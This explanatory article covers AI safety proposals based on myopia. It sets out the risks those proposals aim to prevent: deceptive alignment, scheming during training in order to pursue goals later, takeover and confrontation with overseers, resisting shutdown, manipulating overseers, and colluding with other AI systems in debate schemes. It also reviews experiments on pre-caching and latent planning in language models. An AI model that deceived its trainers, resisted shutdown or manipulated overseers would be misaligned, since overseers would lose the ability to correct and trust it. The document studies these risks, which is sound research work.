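# What learned short-range planning in language models means for AI safety proposals based on myopia

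## What does "myopic" mean for an AI system, and why would it be safer?

In AI safety research, a myopic system is one that considers only the output it is about to produce or the task it is doing. Since about 2019, several researchers have proposed building advanced AI out of such systems. They reason that a system that gives no weight to the future has no reason to deceive people now for a later gain. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem like natural candidates because their training begins with guessing the next word of a text. But researchers have found that these models prepare for words well beyond the next one. For example, a model writing verse may choose a rhyme before it writes the line leading to it. How much that finding matters depends on what "myopic" means, and people in this field use the word for several properties.

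### How a language model learns

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In each run of the network, called a forward pass, it processes the text so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a hundred-token reply takes a hundred forward passes. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, note that the network has a fixed amount of processing for each token, whether that token is a comma or the answer to a sum. However, a later pass can read intermediate results from earlier passes.

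In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of existing text and, at every position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of a half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts all the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Throughout pretraining, the network predicts from the true earlier text and not from its own guesses, a practice known as teacher forcing. If it gives "sofa" a higher probability than the true token, "mat", this raises the loss at that position, but the network still predicts the next token from text containing "mat", so a bad guess never alters the text that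 follows.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own outputs and receives rewards for them. The reward may come from a human rater, a second model that imitates human raters, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. This is called on-policy training because the model learns from what it has itself produced, and here an early choice does change what follows.

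Reinforcement learning divides its work into episodes. An episode is one complete run-through of a task, over which reward adds up: a game of chess, say, or a conversation with one user. Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines the quantity that an agent tries to make large, the return from step t onwards, as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one; with γ at 0.5, for less than a thousandth. Murphy gives a rule of thumb: an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T behaves as if it expected to live for about T steps, so that a γ of 0.95 amounts to twenty steps, or two seconds if a step lasts a tenth of a second. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward is left, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic. Designers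 often have mathematical reasons for discounting that have nothing to do with safety. In a task without an end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a γ below 1 keeps the return finite.

### A short-sighted process and a short-sighted model

Setting γ to zero is an example of myopic training, which adjusts each output based only on its own immediate loss or reward, not on its effects on later ones. Some developers want this property in the training process for its own sake, as in MONA, a training method that David Lindner of Google DeepMind explained in an interview with Filan (2025). Most of the safety argument, though, concerns the trained model, and myopic training does not guarantee a myopic model. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay by proponents of the idea, acknowledges this. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of a model that developers train to collect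 as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes, but that learns the goal of collecting gold coins over all time. The two goals may earn the same reward within the ten minutes, so training would not directly discourage the longer-term one.

Myopia can refer to three properties of a trained model, which a chess example can help distinguish. Suppose a club replays a recorded game between two masters, stops before every move, and gives contestants a point each time they guess the move the master played next. One contestant is a strong player who looks ten moves ahead before each guess, because masters also look ahead and their moves make no sense otherwise. She cares only about guessing the next move correctly.

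She lacks cognitive myopia, the property of not representing or reasoning about the future at all. A contestant who had it would have to guess from the look of the present position, and would guess badly. A language model with cognitive myopia would likewise predict the next token worse, because much text, from chess notation to detective stories, comes from people who had a later point in mind, and the model could form no idea of that point.

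She has value myopia, which means she places no value on anything after the present step, whatever she knows about the future. If the next move is an obvious recapture, she could use the spare minute to study the difficult position that will follow, but she has no reason to, because the later guess is worth nothing to her now. She has even less reason to accept a worse guess at this move in return for better guesses at later ones.

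Consequence-blindness is the property of choosing outputs without regard to their effects. It hardly matters with a recorded game, because no guess can change a game that is already over. It starts to matter if the club switches to a live game in a room where the masters can hear the guesses. A contestant who wants the highest total might call out a dull exchange of pieces, hoping to nudge the masters into a simple position whose moves are easy to predict. She would have to care about later guesses to do that. But a value-myopic player can also gain by influencing the game, since she can announce a move so confidently that the master plays it and she immediately earns her point.

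Abram Demski's *IID vs Myopia* (2019) identifies this loophole formally. It describes an objective as a table of weights that specify how much the nth decision should value the ith reward. "Absolute myopia" puts a weight of 1 on the decision's own reward and 0 on all others, while ordinary discounting lets the weights shrink with distance. Absolute myopia does not prevent a prediction that brings about its own truth, because the prediction earns its reward at the same step where the system makes it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher and one of the main proponents of myopia, replied under the essay that he wanted a stricter objective that is "just a function of the agent's output" and disregards what the output does.

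A system can also be consequence-blind without being value-myopic. Consider a contestant who wants the best total score over a recorded game. She spends easy moves studying the hard ones ahead, perhaps losing a little accuracy on the easy ones, but she never names a move in order to influence anything.

Saying what a network "cares about" or "values" is shorthand for how it would behave when present and future rewards conflict. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives a minimal test, in which an agent can press a button to gain 1 point in the current episode but loses 10 in the next. A reward-maximising agent that values only the present presses every time. An agent that holds back is giving up reward now for reward later, which the essay treats as the core of deception.

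### The present step and the present episode

The button test spans two episodes, but myopia can also apply to the steps within a single episode. *AI Safety via Market Making* (Hubinger, 2020) separates per-step from per-episode myopia. In the guessing contest, a player with per-step myopia cares only about her current guess. A player with per-episode myopia cares about her total for the whole game, so she will lose a point at move 12 to gain three by move 30, but she won't give up anything today to do better in next week's contest. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs at least this much foresight, because winning a game like chess sometimes requires sacrificing a piece for a later advantage.

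Hubinger expects per-step myopia to be easier to verify than per-episode myopia. An inspector would only have to check that the model does not optimise over many steps, whereas confirming per-episode myopia means establishing whether any such optimisation stops at the end of the episode. The per-step check is still delicate, because the contestant who looks ten moves ahead does many-step search just to make one guess. An inspector would have to distinguish search about the game from search over her own future scores.

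Training can also reward a model for looking beyond the episode its designers defined. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, a unit such as one game that designers decide to call an episode, from the incentivised episode, the period over which training actually pushes the model to optimise. He describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Agents trained with policy-gradient methods, a common type, took the 1 point, as a system that ignores the next episode should. Q-learning, another standard method, was nominally just as short-sighted, but its training could still reward a longer view. Two of the five Q-learning agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces came to cooperate with their successors almost 90% of the time.

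### The argument that short-sighted systems have no motive to deceive

Myopia would remove the danger of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to keep its goals and pursue them later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a robot on a grid. The designers want it to go to corner A, but it has acquired the goal of reaching corner B. It will make five runs. The first two are training, and if it heads for B in either of them, the training algorithm will change its goal to A. A robot that knows this and wants to reach B as often as possible will pretend to want A during training, because it can then reach B on the remaining three runs, whereas going to B straight away would get it there only once.

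The paper lists three conditions for such behaviour: the model has an objective that extends across parameter updates, it has some understanding of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. Myopia removes the first condition. A robot that wants only to reach B on the current run goes there immediately and openly, and training corrects it. The argument is that a short-sighted model with bad goals reveals them during training, so safety does not depend on the model having good goals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps the premise by including the pursuit of a long-horizon goal in its definition of deceptive alignment.

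In the chess club, the equivalent would be a contestant who plans to become the club's trusted analyst and then use that position to rig a match she has bet on. She names the right moves all season to earn the club's trust. A contestant who cares only about her next guess has no use for that trust, even if she is just as dishonest.

Per-episode value myopia is enough to prevent this kind of deception, in which a model deceives during training to gain something afterward. Cognitive myopia would also prevent it but would make the model much less capable, and myopic training alone would not prevent it, because of the gold-coin problem. Carlsmith gives about 25% odds that a capable, goal-directed model trained with standard methods would be scheming for later power. He argues that if no takeover is feasible for at least six months, and a model cares only about reward within an episode shorter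 than that, it has no incentive to help with a takeover. It might even report other AI systems' plans if reporting earned it reward.

This reassurance weakens as episodes lengthen, and developers who want AI to carry out long projects have reason to train on long episodes. Carlsmith also points out that a model concerned only with the present episode can still hide its aims if people would otherwise shut it down halfway through. Ruling that out requires per-step value myopia. *Non-myopia stories* describes other things a system could do if it valued what comes later. It could avoid behaviour that it doesn't want training to reinforce, or collude with its opponent in safety schemes where two AI systems debate each other repeatedly.

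Power and resources are useful mainly for what an agent can do with them later, so an agent that cares less about the future has less reason to gather them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) formalizes this for a misaligned agent deciding whether to confront the humans who might switch it off. In its model, confrontation is the better choice for the agent if and only if its discount factor is above a threshold, γ*, between 0 and 1. A sufficiently steep discount would therefore be enough to prevent confrontation, even without perfect value myopia. But the theorem takes the discount factor as given, and nobody can extract such a number from a trained language model.

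*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, because a system that is off achieves very little. A system that values nothing beyond the present step would also lack this reason to resist shutdown. But the paper also describes an agent that comes to treat its own survival as an end in itself. Value myopia offers no protection there, since a system can want to be on at the present moment. *Open Problems with Myopia* acknowledges the general difficulty. An agent could myopically pursue the goal "do not press the button", and any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. The essay judges such goals unlikely to matter in practice because training would have no easy path to them.

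Value myopia, however strict, cannot prevent manipulation that is rewarded immediately. That requires consequence-blindness. In the essay's example, a myopic system that seeks its overseer's approval has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry, because the approval arrives within the same step. The contestant who talks the master into a move is a milder case. Consequence-blindness removes this incentive, along with the instrumental reasons to deceive, gather power and resist shutdown, because all of these depend on how an output affects the world. It is also the hardest property to combine with useful work, since people usually want an AI agent for its effects. A consequence-blind system can still produce harmful outputs. A contestant asked to predict a ruthless attacker's moves will name ruthless attacks without wishing to win, and a consequence-blind model asked to predict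 a schemer's words will similarly write a scheme.

Even an agent with perfect value myopia may act as if it cared about later episodes, depending on how it reasons about itself. In the button example, suppose the agent in each episode knows it is a copy of the one before, so it can infer that its predecessor made the same choice. Pressing then leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points and refraining leaves it with 0, so refraining is 9 points better even for an agent that values nothing beyond its own episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a second route, through uncertainty. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent is unsure which step it is at. If it thinks the chance that it is past step 1,000 is above one in ten, the expected loss from pressing exceeds the 1 point it would gain. A model that could not tell training from deployment might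 reason the same way. Both cases require a system that reasons in a sophisticated way about its copies or its place in time, and the essay's suggested remedy is a deliberately limited decision theory that never makes such bargains.

### A target of one token and a computation that reaches further

Pretraining seems at first to provide much of the myopia the argument requires. In *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) considers a network that could make a later training question easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. Gradient descent would not favour this. The loss on the earlier question counts against the parts of the network that made the later question easier, while the gain on the later question reinforces whatever parts took advantage of it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, explicitly credits actions for their later effects.

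Demski's reasoning, however, concerns separate training examples, and a single example for a language model is a whole stretch of text. Wu and colleagues call a model myopic when each forward pass optimises only its own loss. Ordinary training does not impose this, because the loss at a later token also shapes the computation at earlier ones. Carlsmith therefore warns against treating the prediction of a single token as an episode and concluding that training never pushes the model to think further ahead. The experiments in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) support this warning, because models trained on next-token prediction behaved non-myopically when the task required it.

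A language model in pretraining is scored on one token at a time, but it learns to compute information that helps it predict later tokens. This is a problem for any safety proposal that requires that no forward pass ever serve a later one. The same evidence may not affect a proposal that requires only that the model never choose a token for its effects, because a model can prepare for later predictions without trying to influence what comes next.

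## Why would training on the next word teach a model to prepare for later words?

Pretraining encourages a language model to prepare for later words in two ways. First, anticipating what comes later can make the next token easier to predict. Second, the network can reuse computation from one token at later tokens, so training also rewards computation that lowers the loss at those later tokens. Researchers can remove the second incentive by changing the training algorithm, but the first would remain because anticipation is part of predicting the next token well.

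### Anticipating later words to predict the next one

Suppose a text describes an animal and continues "The animal is", with either "a" or "an" as the next token. The right choice depends on the noun that follows, since "tiger" takes "a" and "orangutan" takes "an". A model that relied only on how common the two articles are would favour "a" every time and incur a high loss whenever the answer was "an". To predict the article well, a model needs some expectation of the noun. Gradient descent on the loss at the article alone will therefore favour forming that expectation.

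For this reason, AI safety researchers discussing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, predicted that it would plan internally. One wrote that GPT-3 had a time horizon of effectively one token but probably planned ahead anyway, since thinking about the rest of a sentence helps predict its next word. The pressure to plan comes from the training data, and it would be purer for a network trained to predict the moves of a chess program that searches many moves ahead.

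Early users tried the article test on GPT-3 and found that its probabilities shifted towards the article that fitted the animal. The test was rough because the descriptions of the two animals used different words, so the model could have learned that certain phrases tend to come before "an" without representing an orangutan at all.

All of this foresight serves the present token, so even a system with perfect value myopia would have it.

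### How a later loss shapes an earlier computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets each position read intermediate results, called activations, from earlier positions but not from later ones. After the words "The Eiffel Tower", the next token may well be "is", and knowing the tower's location doesn't help predict it. But if the text goes on to name the city, a network that retrieved the location while processing "Tower" already has it available.

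Wu and colleagues derive the training signal that rewards this. A transformer uses the same parameters θ at every position. Pretend for a moment that it has a separate copy for each of the n positions, θ₁ to θₙ, and write ℓⱼ for the expected loss at position j. Because attention reads only backwards, ℓⱼ depends on the copies θ₁ to θⱼ and on no others. The total loss ℓ is the sum of all the ℓⱼ. Setting the copies equal again and applying the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient that training follows:

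∇ℓ = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ Σⱼ₌ᵢⁿ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

Here ∇ᵢℓⱼ describes how the loss at position j responds to a change in the computation at position i. For a text with three positions, the sum has six terms:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | ∇₁ℓ₁ | ∇₁ℓ₂ | ∇₁ℓ₃ |
| Computation at position 2 | none | ∇₂ℓ₂ | ∇₂ℓ₃ |
| Computation at position 3 | none | none | ∇₃ℓ₃ |

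The diagonal terms train each forward pass to predict its own next token, while the off-diagonal terms train it to compute information that later passes can use. A sequence of 64 positions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, but when Wu and colleagues measured both parts in a model with 410 million parameters, the diagonal part was larger throughout training.

Suppose a network has room to compute one more feature at position 5. Feature A would cut the loss at position 5 by 0.1. Feature B wouldn't help at position 5 but would cut the loss at position 9 by 0.3. Ordinary gradient descent minimises the sum of the losses, so it favours B, even though the model then predicts slightly worse at position 5 than it could have. Myopic descent keeps only the diagonal terms, which measure how the computation at each position affects the loss at that same position. It ignores B's benefit,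 which lies in the off-diagonal term ∇₅ℓ₉, so the network learns A and its total loss ends up 0.2 higher. Ordinary descent would also favour A if B were useful at position 9 in only a quarter of texts, because B's expected benefit would then be 0.075.

Computing B at position 5 is pre-caching, which means computing something that is useless for the present token but useful for a later one. Now suppose that feature A, besides helping position 5, also cut the loss at position 9 by 0.3. Both training methods would learn A, and position 9 would benefit from work that position 5 needed anyway. Wu and colleagues call features like A breadcrumbs. Breadcrumbs can also put information about a later word in a model's activations, so finding such information is not enough to show that the model pre-caches.

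### Measuring how much a model gives up

Researchers can separate the two explanations by training a model that cannot learn to pre-cache and measuring how much worse it does. They do this with a stop-gradient, an instruction that leaves the forward calculation unchanged but blocks the training signal from passing backward. A later position can still use what earlier positions computed, but its loss can no longer change how they compute it.

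Wu and colleagues call parameters θ̃ myopic if they satisfy

θ̃ ∈ argmin over θ of Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

If the earlier passes keep using θ̃, no other parameters for the present pass would predict its own token better on average. Minimising each position's loss with shared parameters would not make the model myopic, because changing those parameters also changes the earlier passes, so training would again reward preparation. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach. In the example with features A and B, it is 0.2.

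A small gap can hide a great deal of sacrifice. If A cut the present loss by 0.30 and B cut the later loss by 0.31, the gap would be only 0.01, yet the ordinary model would be giving up 0.30 at position 5 to help position 9. Wu and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, the local myopia bonus. They take a trained model with parameters θ*, keep its activations at all earlier positions, and ask how much better the present pass could do if it served only its own token:

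ĉ(θ*) = max over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

Here the bonus would be 0.30. A model with a large bonus is sacrificing a lot of present accuracy, whatever its gap.

### Limited capacity and the missing reward for steering

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory and game theory, proposed a toy model that shows where the sacrifice occurs. The data are triples (x, y, z), and the task is to predict y from x, then z from x and y. A component f turns x into an internal summary, g₁ predicts y from the summary, and g₂ predicts z from the summary and the true y. Training adjusts g₁ to reduce errors about y, g₂ to reduce errors about z, and f to reduce both.

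If the summary is small, f has to divide it between the two predictions. When y is easy to predict, most of the summary will hold information for predicting z, which may make the prediction of y worse. The output component g₁ has no such tradeoff, because g₂ receives the true y rather than g₁'s prediction of it. Distorting that prediction therefore could not improve the prediction of z.

A pretrained transformer may use less of its computation on the current token to prepare for a later one. But training does not reward it for raising a token's probability in order to make the rest of the text easier to predict, because under teacher forcing the rest of the text is already fixed. On-policy training removes this condition, because the model generates the text itself.

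One researcher proposed testing for such steering by inserting long runs of an invented word, "jrzxd", at random places in the training text and checking whether the model predicts the word more often than it occurs. A model that accepted a loss now for easier predictions later would overpredict the word, because a run of the same word is very easy to continue. The researcher expected GPT-3 not to do this, since nothing in its training adjusts present output probabilities based on future reward.

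Oesterheld also thought that a model with unlimited capacity would not sacrifice present accuracy, because the trade-off arises only when computations for the present and the future compete for the same resources. With enough capacity, the network in the example would compute both A and B. Preparing would also be less useful, since a later pass could compute from the text whatever an earlier pass had not. Real models have limited capacity, so only experiments can show how much present accuracy they sacrifice.

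### What the experiments measured

Wu and colleagues started with a task they designed to require pre-caching. At each of 64 positions, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ. With probability p, it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers; otherwise, it repeats xₙ. The output at a position never depends on the sine of that position's own number, but if the network computes and stores one sine per position, it can later add up ten stored results. Without them, it would have to calculate ten sines in a single layer.

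At p = 0.3, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Ordinary training reached 0.096 even at p = 0.01, when each sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. Wu and colleagues then used simple linear models, called probes, to test what information the activations contained. In the ordinary network, the first layer held the sine of the current number but no earlier sines, which appeared in the second layer. A network would need this order to store results first and collect them later.

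Multiplication is a less artificial case. A network the size of the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers with 99% accuracy after ordinary training and 26% after myopic training. In another comparison, Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. The longer padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy, apparently because it used the forward passes on those zeros to work on the answer. The myopic model's accuracy on five-digit pairs fell from 39% to 5%. It did not benefit from the passes on padding, and the longer input probably made the relevant digits harder to find.

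Ordinary language needed much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens and compared their average loss, or cross-entropy:

| Training | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic, with the ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

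The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model typically gave the true token a probability about 11% lower than the ordinary model did. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so the ordinary model gave up little accuracy on the present token. A model that could see only the current token did far worse than either, and myopic training kept about 94% of the improvement that ordinary training gained from the earlier text. At this size, most of the useful information that one position left for another was breadcrumbs, a by-product of predicting the present token. The myopic model did better at the start of a sequence, where it could use all its computation on the present token, but fell behind as the text grew longer.

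Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size. They concluded that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest model.

These runs used sequences of only 64 tokens, so they could not reward preparation for anything further away, and longer texts might show a larger gap. The Pythia models also started from published checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training, so myopic training had to undo existing pre-caching within 10 million short sequences. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from switching methods partway. If larger models had more pre-caching to undo, this could exaggerate how much the gap grows with model size.

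Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had earlier trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the settings separately for each design. They reported that blocking gradients barely hurt performance at the smallest size but hurt it more as the models got larger. This agrees with the Pythia result but is weak additional evidence, because they published no figures and called the runs preliminary.

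Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, repeated the comparison with very small language models. On simple children's stories, also cut into 64-token pieces, the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the GPT-2 gap, even though these models are smaller, so model size cannot be the only factor.

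The two studies used different data and blocked the training signal at different points. Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust the parameters that convert earlier activations into a form attention can read. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the signal after that conversion, which is stricter and may explain part of the difference between the two gaps. We therefore can't reliably estimate the size of one gap from the other, though both show a benefit from pre-caching.

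Rofin and colleagues also examined which abilities depend on pre-caching. Myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as ordinary ones, so simple syntax did not need it. But myopic models could not learn a task that required one layer to record, at each position, the token just before it, and a later layer to search those records. A record does not help predict the next token at the position where it is made, so myopic training never rewards making it. Language models use similar two-layer circuits to continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text.

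Rofin and colleagues identify a third source of useful-looking information, circuit sharing. Since a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, a feature needed for the prediction at one position also appears at positions where it is not needed. They measured this in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented even squares that did not affect the next legal move. Pre-caching contributed to those representations, but circuit sharing appeared to contribute more. A model can therefore carry information at a position that is useful later, even if training never rewarded it for preparing that information there.

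In the same paper, Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching explains why later words can be read from a model's activations. They switched off individual features in Gemma 2, a Google language model, and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. They then checked which features helped a simple linear predictor predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features that mainly affected later predictions helped less than features that mainly affected the next one. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but the result is an average over ordinary text and could easily hide a few passages that need real preparation.

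Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, measured the conflict between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones. They gave the network two steps per token. The first stores information for later positions, and the second predicts the next token. The network soon discards the second step's activations. Separating the two jobs lowered the loss at every model size they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion.

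The advantage of separation grew with scale because the extra step also gives the network more computation. Monea and colleagues included a control with the same extra step in which one set of activations still did both jobs. Separation beat this control by about 0.02 at every size, so the disadvantage of combining the two jobs stayed nearly constant while the models grew about thirtyfold. They trained these models from scratch on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, which avoids both main weaknesses of the Pythia runs. The experiment does not measure the myopia gap, because both designs could learn to prepare. It does show that the trade-off Oesterheld attributed to limited capacity had not begun to disappear at 1.68 billion parameters.

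### Why teacher forcing can weaken the reward for planning

The off-diagonal terms reward preparation only while later tokens remain hard to predict. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that teacher forcing can make those tokens too easy to predict, because the model sees the true beginning of an answer when predicting the rest.

One test uses a graph shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write out the path. Suppose the answer is 7, 4, 6, 1. Choosing 4 requires looking ahead, since several nodes connect to 7 and only one leads to 1. The simplest method is to trace the path backwards from the goal. But training uses teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct earlier nodes when it predicts the next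 one. Once it has been shown the 4, the model can find 6 by looking up the one connection that leads outwards from 4.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The model quickly learns the lookup, and the losses on the later nodes fall towards zero, leaving almost no gradient from those nodes that could teach it to trace the path. Only the loss on the first node still rewards planning, and a partly correct method doesn't lower it. If tracing the path took five steps and the network had ten candidate operations for each, it would have to find one combination among 100,000 with no sign of progress.

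In the experiments, models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly but chose an arm at random on new graphs of the same shape, so their accuracy was about 20% on graphs with five arms. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a wrong first node, the models usually followed its arm to the end, as the lookup would. Both transformers and Mamba, a different network design, failed in this way. Training on reversed paths solved the problem, because each step backwards from the goal has only one possible answer. Hiding the true answer during training, so that the model had to predict every node from the graph alone, also worked on some of the easier graphs.

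*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why predicting further ahead helps. It analyses a simplified two-layer network and argues that a loss on a more distant token trains part of a path-finding circuit that the network cannot learn from next-token loss alone.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that stories pose a similar problem. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The novelist had to plan the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model that sees both the conflict and the backstory can learn to predict the resolution without learning to plan such a story.

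Later work narrows the claim considerably. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made the star task learnable with small changes to the standard method. One was to randomly hide or replace some of the true nodes during training. If the 4 is missing, the model has to find 6 by tracing back from the goal, which teaches it a shorter version of the full task. Listing each arm's connections in order, mixed in with those of other arms, also helped. These solutions still struggled as graphs grew, so planning remains difficult, but not impossible, to learn with teacher forcing.

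The result also depends on whether the information is in the prompt or in the model's parameters. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) used one large, fixed star graph whose connections the model memorised in its parameters. After next-token training on some complete paths, the model found paths to endpoints whose full routes it had never seen. Its internal representations placed nodes closer together when they were closer on the graph, which turned a long chain of lookups into something nearer to a single comparison. Much of what a language model needs to plan ordinary text, such as which words rhyme, is also stored in its parameters. Failure on a new graph in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot plan a line of verse.

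### What blocking the gradients would and would not remove

Training does not reward a stop-gradient transformer for a computation whose only benefit is at a later position. It therefore gives the model no incentive to work on a hard answer during meaningless padding, as the ordinary multiplication model did. Wu and colleagues suggest that such models might be safer or easier to interpret, since an inspector could assume that each forward pass computes only what helps predict its own next token. Circuit sharing weakens that assumption, because shared parameters can produce a feature at positions where it does not help predict the next token.

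A myopic model, trained with the gradients from later losses blocked, would still learn to anticipate later words. It has to choose between "a" and "an", and expecting the right noun lowers its loss at the article. Similarly, if knowing the end of a line of verse helps predict the word in the middle, myopic training rewards the model for working out the end. Later forward passes can then use that expectation as breadcrumbs, even though no later loss helped to shape it. Such a model could therefore choose a rhyme early and write towards it, provided that the rhyme helped each forward pass predict its own next word.

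The change would also make models less accurate, by an amount that seems to grow with model size, and it would not control what models learn after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can credit an early token for a later reward without sending gradients back through attention, so a stop-gradient there would not block that credit.

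## What planning has been found inside language models?

Training can encourage language models to prepare for later words, but only experiments on trained models can show how much they do it. Researchers can often predict a model's later words from its activations, and some have called this planning. Stronger evidence comes from changing those activations and checking whether the text changes.

### What should count as a plan

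Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by two conditions. Suppose a model has read n tokens. It is planning if its activations contain a representation of some later token or idea, t, with both of these effects:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to produce words before t that lead up to it.

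Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. In one of their tests, which resembles one that early users tried on GPT-3, the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before a noun. The prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", and the likely continuation is "an accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is".

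They then switched such features off, which made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly favoured "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect when the right article was "a", which the models favour anyway.

A contrasting example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This satisfies the forward condition. But the model would probably write "is" whether or not it knew the capital, so there is no backward planning.

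Latent planning is therefore different from pre-caching. The Austin representation could be pre-cached, since it doesn't help predict "is", but it doesn't meet the definition of a plan. The accountant representation meets that definition but isn't pre-caching, because it helps choose the next token.

Both conditions are about causes, which a probe cannot establish. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, a probe trained on its activations at "6" could predict the next several numbers, even though the model can produce them without a plan by adding two each time. Probes can also pick up information that a network never uses.

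### Predicting later text from activations

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, showed early on that activations contain information about later tokens. They took a single activation vector from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to recover tokens beyond the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next token is "New", and they tried to recover "York" from the vector at "in". Their best method inserted the vector into a separate run of the model, after an artificial prompt trained to bring out the vector's contents. It recovered the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only word-pair frequencies.

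Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J was more than 90% confident of its next token and 26% where its confidence was below 30%. Pal and colleagues tested only passages where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours easy text. The transplant shows that one vector can carry enough information to produce "York" in another context, but not that the model used this information to choose the words before "York". "New York" is also so close to a single unit that anticipating its second half takes little foresight.

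In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the much broader claim that models plan part of their response as soon as they read the prompt. They trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything, to predict properties of the whole response. These included its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal a story would introduce and the answer to a multiple-choice question. The probes did better than chance on all of them, and they still worked on a different set of prompts from the one they were trained on. The probes also predicted response length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues left open whether the representations the probes detected influence the response.

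Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They first reproduced the probing result with similar accuracy on Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta. Then they paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If a decision about the animal was stored there, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. Every model they tried switched in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change.

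The plan could still be spread over several tokens, so replacing one might not be enough. But the stories gave little sign of backward planning. In one, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage, but the adjectives would suit a cat or a mouse equally well. The probes may instead have learned which animals tend to follow which story openings. A story that starts at a pond is likely to include a frog, and a probe could predict this from the opening even if the model had not chosen a frog.

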